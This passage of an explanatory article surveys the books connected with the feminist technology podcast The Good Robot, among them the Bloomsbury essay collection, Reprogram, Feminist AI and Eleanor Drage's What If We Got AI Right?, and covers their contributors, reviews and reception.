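The two hosts edited *The Good Robot: Why Technology Needs Feminism*, which Bloomsbury published on 22 February 2024. It contains 22 short essays by 24 authors. An earlier publications list from the University of Cambridge Centre for Gender Studies lists the book for late 2023 with a milder subtitle, *Feminist Voices on the Future of Technology*. The same list includes it in a series edited by the philosopher Rosi Braidotti, who also wrote one of the essays.

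In the full table of contents, listed by the German bookseller Schweitzer, every essay's title begins with "Good Technology", and most titles go on to answer the podcast's first question in a few words, such as "Is Messy" or "Challenges Power". The editors give their answer in the title of their introduction, "Good Technology Is Feminist". They sorted the essays into five parts, on relations, systems, designs, visions and rebellions. The book has 224 pages and 46 illustrations, so the essays probably average less than ten pages.

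Gates Cambridge described the book as building on discussions from the podcast. At least nine contributors had been guests before it came out: Braidotti, Hayles, Goswami, Dihal, D'Ignazio, Jason Edward Lewis, Wendy Chun, Jack Halberstam and Anne Anlin Cheng. The public descriptions of the book do not explain how the interviews became essays. The guests may have written something new, or the editors may have worked from the transcripts. Either way, the format changed from a series of questions, some of which the guests had not chosen, to an essay with one claim in its title.

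Some of the titles follow closely from what the authors said in their interviews. Dihal told the hosts in 2021 that old science fiction still shapes what people expect of AI, and her essay is called "Good Technology Needs Good Stories". Hayles said on the podcast that a good relationship with technology must also be good for the planet, and her answer is that good technology is "biophilic", or roughly, on the side of living things.

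Goswami answers that good technology "needs an emergency exit door". This is a natural conclusion for someone whose team spent six months on a login screen because relatives might be reading women's phones. Those women need to be able to get out of an app quickly and without leaving traces. The other two guests from the podcast's first day, Williams and Priyadarshi, did not write for the book.

The contributors disagree about what good technology is. Drage and McInerney write in *The Good Robot Book*, a page on the podcast's website, that some want to make AI more inclusive, while others would rather step back from new technology entirely and leave social media. The editors do not say who holds which view, but the essay titles give some idea. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, calls good technology "inclusive", and David Adelani, then at University College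 London, calls it "participatory". The first essay is "Good Technology Is Cooperative", by Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google Research, and the last is "Good Technology Is a Fantasy", by Halberstam, a professor at Columbia University.

Whether inclusion is enough depends a lot on the technology. Williams's mother would clearly be better off with a voice assistant that understood her. But including more people in the data behind predictive policing would not answer McInerney's objection to the practice itself, and it might even make the software easier to sell.

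Stepping back has its own limits. Someone can leave social media, though they may lose friends or work. It is harder to avoid the software an employer uses to sort job applications, because the employer chooses it. Refusing such software takes a law, a union or a campaign, all of which need people who understand how the software works. The two camps may therefore need each other more than the editors' summary suggests.

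*Choice*, a magazine that reviews academic books for librarians, called the Bloomsbury book "a marvelous collection of 22 short essays". Schweitzer reproduces only this sentence, the kind of praise publishers select for publicity, and it doesn't identify which essays the reviewer found convincing.

### Republished, live and planned

AIhub, a website run by the Association for the Understanding of Artificial Intelligence, has been reposting selected episodes since at least 2023. By May 2026, it had reposted 15 of the 25 latest episodes that Buzzsprout listed that January, including both episodes on the EU AI Act and one on lithium mining in Chile's Atacama desert.

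Some of the ten episodes AIhub left out have little to do with AI, such as Elizabeth Wilson's on feminism and biology and Kyla Wazana Tompkins's on food law. But it also left out Aisha Sobey on anti-fat bias in AI and Janneke Parrish on trade unions in technology companies. AIhub's readers are mostly interested in AI research, so they get a version of the podcast with more about AI and somewhat less about bodies and labour. AIhub does not publish figures for how many of them listen.

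The live recording with Helen Hester took place at the Tech Transformed conference in London. McInerney asked Hester, who studies feminism, technology and the future of work, whether technology can save us from housework. The hosts released the 37-minute conversation as an ordinary episode, and AIhub reposted it. It is the only one of those 25 episodes described as live in Buzzsprout's short descriptions, so the hosts seem to have recorded live only occasionally.

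The hosts also planned to teach. The Good Robot's website lists Nomisha Kurian, an education researcher at Cambridge, as the podcast's Youth Inclusion Consultant. She was working with them on "innovative teaching services and educational programs" based on the podcast. Kurian had already designed and run a scheme for 286 low-income and state-school students across the UK. It was meant to help more of them into higher education, and it won her a Cambridge award for applied research.

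It is not clear whether the programme ever ran. The website describes it only as in development and does not mention a course, a school or a date. The page is also old, since it calls *Feminist AI*, due in September 2023, an upcoming book. The programme could have started since then, or the three of them could have dropped it.

### Reprogram

Drage and McInerney wrote the book *Reprogram* together for Princeton University Press. The Centre for Gender Studies listed it with a date of 2024 and a subtitle beginning "Why the Tech Industry". A later staff profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Kerry McInerney (Nee Mackereth)*, listed it as forthcoming in 2026, with the subtitle *Why Big Tech is Broken and How Feminism Can Fix It*. That profile still includes a fellowship for 2023–2024, so the 2026 date may be an old estimate.

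The book's exact publication date and final subtitle remain unconfirmed. Suomalainen, a Finnish chain, lists it as in stock at €39.95, which suggests that it has been published. Backstory, a London bookshop, lists it at £22. Neither gives a publication date or subtitle.

*Reprogram*, by McInerney and Drage, argues that the AI industry and its products are failing women, according to the description both shops use. Its examples are discrimination in the workforce and assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which companies have made feminine and subservient. It then turns to people who are trying to do better, including computer scientists "programming beyond the gender binary" and union members standing up to large technology companies. McInerney and Drage want to persuade readers that changing AI is possible as well as necessary.

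This is more confident than the podcast. The hosts have spent years asking guests whether good technology is possible, and they concluded in an episode about the Bloomsbury book that it is "always complicit". The two positions are compatible, since a technology can improve a great deal and still be complicit. But a book that promises to explain how feminism can "fix" Big Tech has to show that the activists' methods work beyond a few admirable cases. A union might, for instance, win better conditions at one company without changing what the company builds.

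The booksellers' description of *Reprogram* does not mention the podcast, but the hosts had been interviewing people on the book's main subjects while it was in preparation. One guest, Parrish, co-founded Apple Together, a "solidarity union" at Apple, and the company fired her in October 2021. Felienne Hermans, who designed Hedy, a language for teaching programming that works in 70 human languages, discussed whether programming languages can be feminist. Stina Hasse Jørgensen and Frederik Juutilainen talked about other ways a voice assistant could sound. Any of these guests could appear in the book.

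### Feminist AI

*Feminist AI* has a different origin from the Bloomsbury book. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence describes it as a key output of the Gender and Technology project, which also produced the podcast. Drage and McInerney, who edited the Bloomsbury book, edited this one with Browne and Cave. Oxford University Press published it in 2023, a few months before the Bloomsbury book. *Feminist AI* is much bigger and more academic, with 21 chapters in 432 pages.

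Nine of the 24 authors in the Bloomsbury book also wrote for *Feminist AI*, including Hayles, Mitchell, Dihal and Os Keyes. Hayles, one of the podcast's first guests, returned to the podcast to discuss symbiosis "from bacteria to AI" and later endorsed Drage's *What If We Got AI Right?*. The podcast probably helped the editors find authors for *Feminist AI*, and the book probably brought guests to the podcast.

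Several chapters develop points that listeners would recognise. McInerney's chapter, published under the name Mackereth, covers predictive policing and gender-based violence, which she had already raised on Radical AI. She takes an abolitionist approach, questioning policing and prisons themselves.

Agüera y Arcas, Mitchell and Alexander Todorov wrote about the return of physiognomy, the old practice of judging character from looks. The hosts have attacked the same idea in a Hot Take on software said to detect sexuality. Lewis and three co-authors drew on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota knowledge to propose that people and computers should have obligations to each other.

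Ericka Johnson of Linköping University called the book a "true tour de force" in the Italian journal Tecnoscienza. Johnson (2025), in *Feminist AI*, praised the range of the book's contributors, who include activists, artists and people from the technology industry as well as academics. She picked out Judy Wajcman and Erin Young's chapter, which questions whether there could be an objective measure of fairness. If they are right, engineers cannot make a system fair just by removing bias, because someone has to decide what counts as fair. She also noted Hayles's call for feminists to build alliances with the people, often men, who already work on AI. Hayles gave much the same advice on the podcast.

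Johnson's main complaint was that only three of the chapters were free to read at first, which was a problem for poorer institutions and their students. By the time of her review, all of them appeared to be free on the publisher's website. She also hoped that the word "feminist" in the title would not put off colleagues who think feminist theory has nothing to do with their work.

Kimberlyn Harrison was just as positive in a review for a University of Texas website. Harrison sorted the chapters of *Feminist AI* into three loose groups that trace the history of AI, criticise current practice, and imagine alternatives. The first group includes Cave, Dihal, Drage and McInerney's chapter on the popular image of the AI engineer over the past century. Harrison thought the collection could reach as many readers as Safiya Noble's *Algorithms of Oppression* and Ruha Benjamin's *Race After Technology*,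 two of the best-known books on racism in technology. That seems optimistic for a long academic book with a list price of $85, though free chapters should help.

Both reviewers were sympathetic to feminist theory, and neither seriously disputed any chapter's argument. A computer scientist who thinks bias is a technical problem might have written a tougher review.

### What If We Got AI Right?

Drage wrote *What If We Got AI Right?* alone, for general readers. Profile Books gives its publication date as 16 July 2026, and Drage reads the audiobook. The publisher does not present it as a tie-in to the podcast.

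Drage's *What If We Got AI Right?* (2026) is subtitled *How to stop catastrophising and build an ethical future*. According to the publisher's description, people are so focused on whether AI will bring utopia or apocalypse that they neglect the industry's present problems, including biased police algorithms and large companies' hold over governments. Drage wants to bring feminism, climate politics and reparative justice, which is about making amends for past wrongs, into decisions about what AI is for.

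The podcast covered parts of this earlier. The hosts called the 2023 open letter on pausing AI a possible distraction, and Drage interviewed Alexander Thomas about transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology. The book also takes on "billionaires trying to cheat death". Like the hosts' criticism of the letter, its argument needs evidence that fears about the future hold back work on present harms.

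A July 2026 review was less favourable than the comments from the publisher's chosen readers. *What If We Got AI Right? by Eleanor Drage review*, a short summary on the AI news site AInauten, repeats the review's verdict that the "ambitious guide" fails to deliver the meaningful answers it promises. The summary does not name the reviewer or the newspaper, but its headline follows the pattern of The Guardian's book reviews, so the original may have appeared there.

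The reviewer began with Drage's claim that people need to recognise AI's "humanity" if they are to thrive alongside it. She means that people make AI, in mines, microchip factories and data-labelling centres, not that it has feelings. Companies, however, talk about it as something formless and mystical. AInauten considered this plain speaking the most useful part of the book. It helps a buyer dealing with a software company to remember that the cloud is someone else's computer and that a "hallucination" is just an error.

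The summary gives no examples of the questions that Drage supposedly leaves unanswered, so it is hard to judge whether the criticism is fair. The endorsements on the publisher's page are positive. The journalist Carole Cadwalladr wrote that Drage proposes ways to "shift power back to the people", and Mitchell praised her account of people who are already doing something about corporate power. But the unnamed reviewer is probably more independent, because publishers ask for endorsements to sell books, and both Mitchell and Hayles had written for Drage before. Drage does not appear to have replied in public.

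### An "award-winning" podcast?

Some descriptions of The Good Robot call it "award-winning", but it is unclear which award this refers to. The best-documented honours belong to McInerney personally. In 2023 she became a New Generation Thinker, under a scheme run by the BBC and a British research council that brings academics' work to radio audiences, and the magazine Computing named her one of its rising stars. In 2022 she was on a list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics and was shortlisted for three other awards. Her CFI profile mentions all of these honours and the podcast, but no prize for the podcast. "Award-winning" may refer to the hosts' own honours, or the podcast may have won a smaller award that its own pages do not name.
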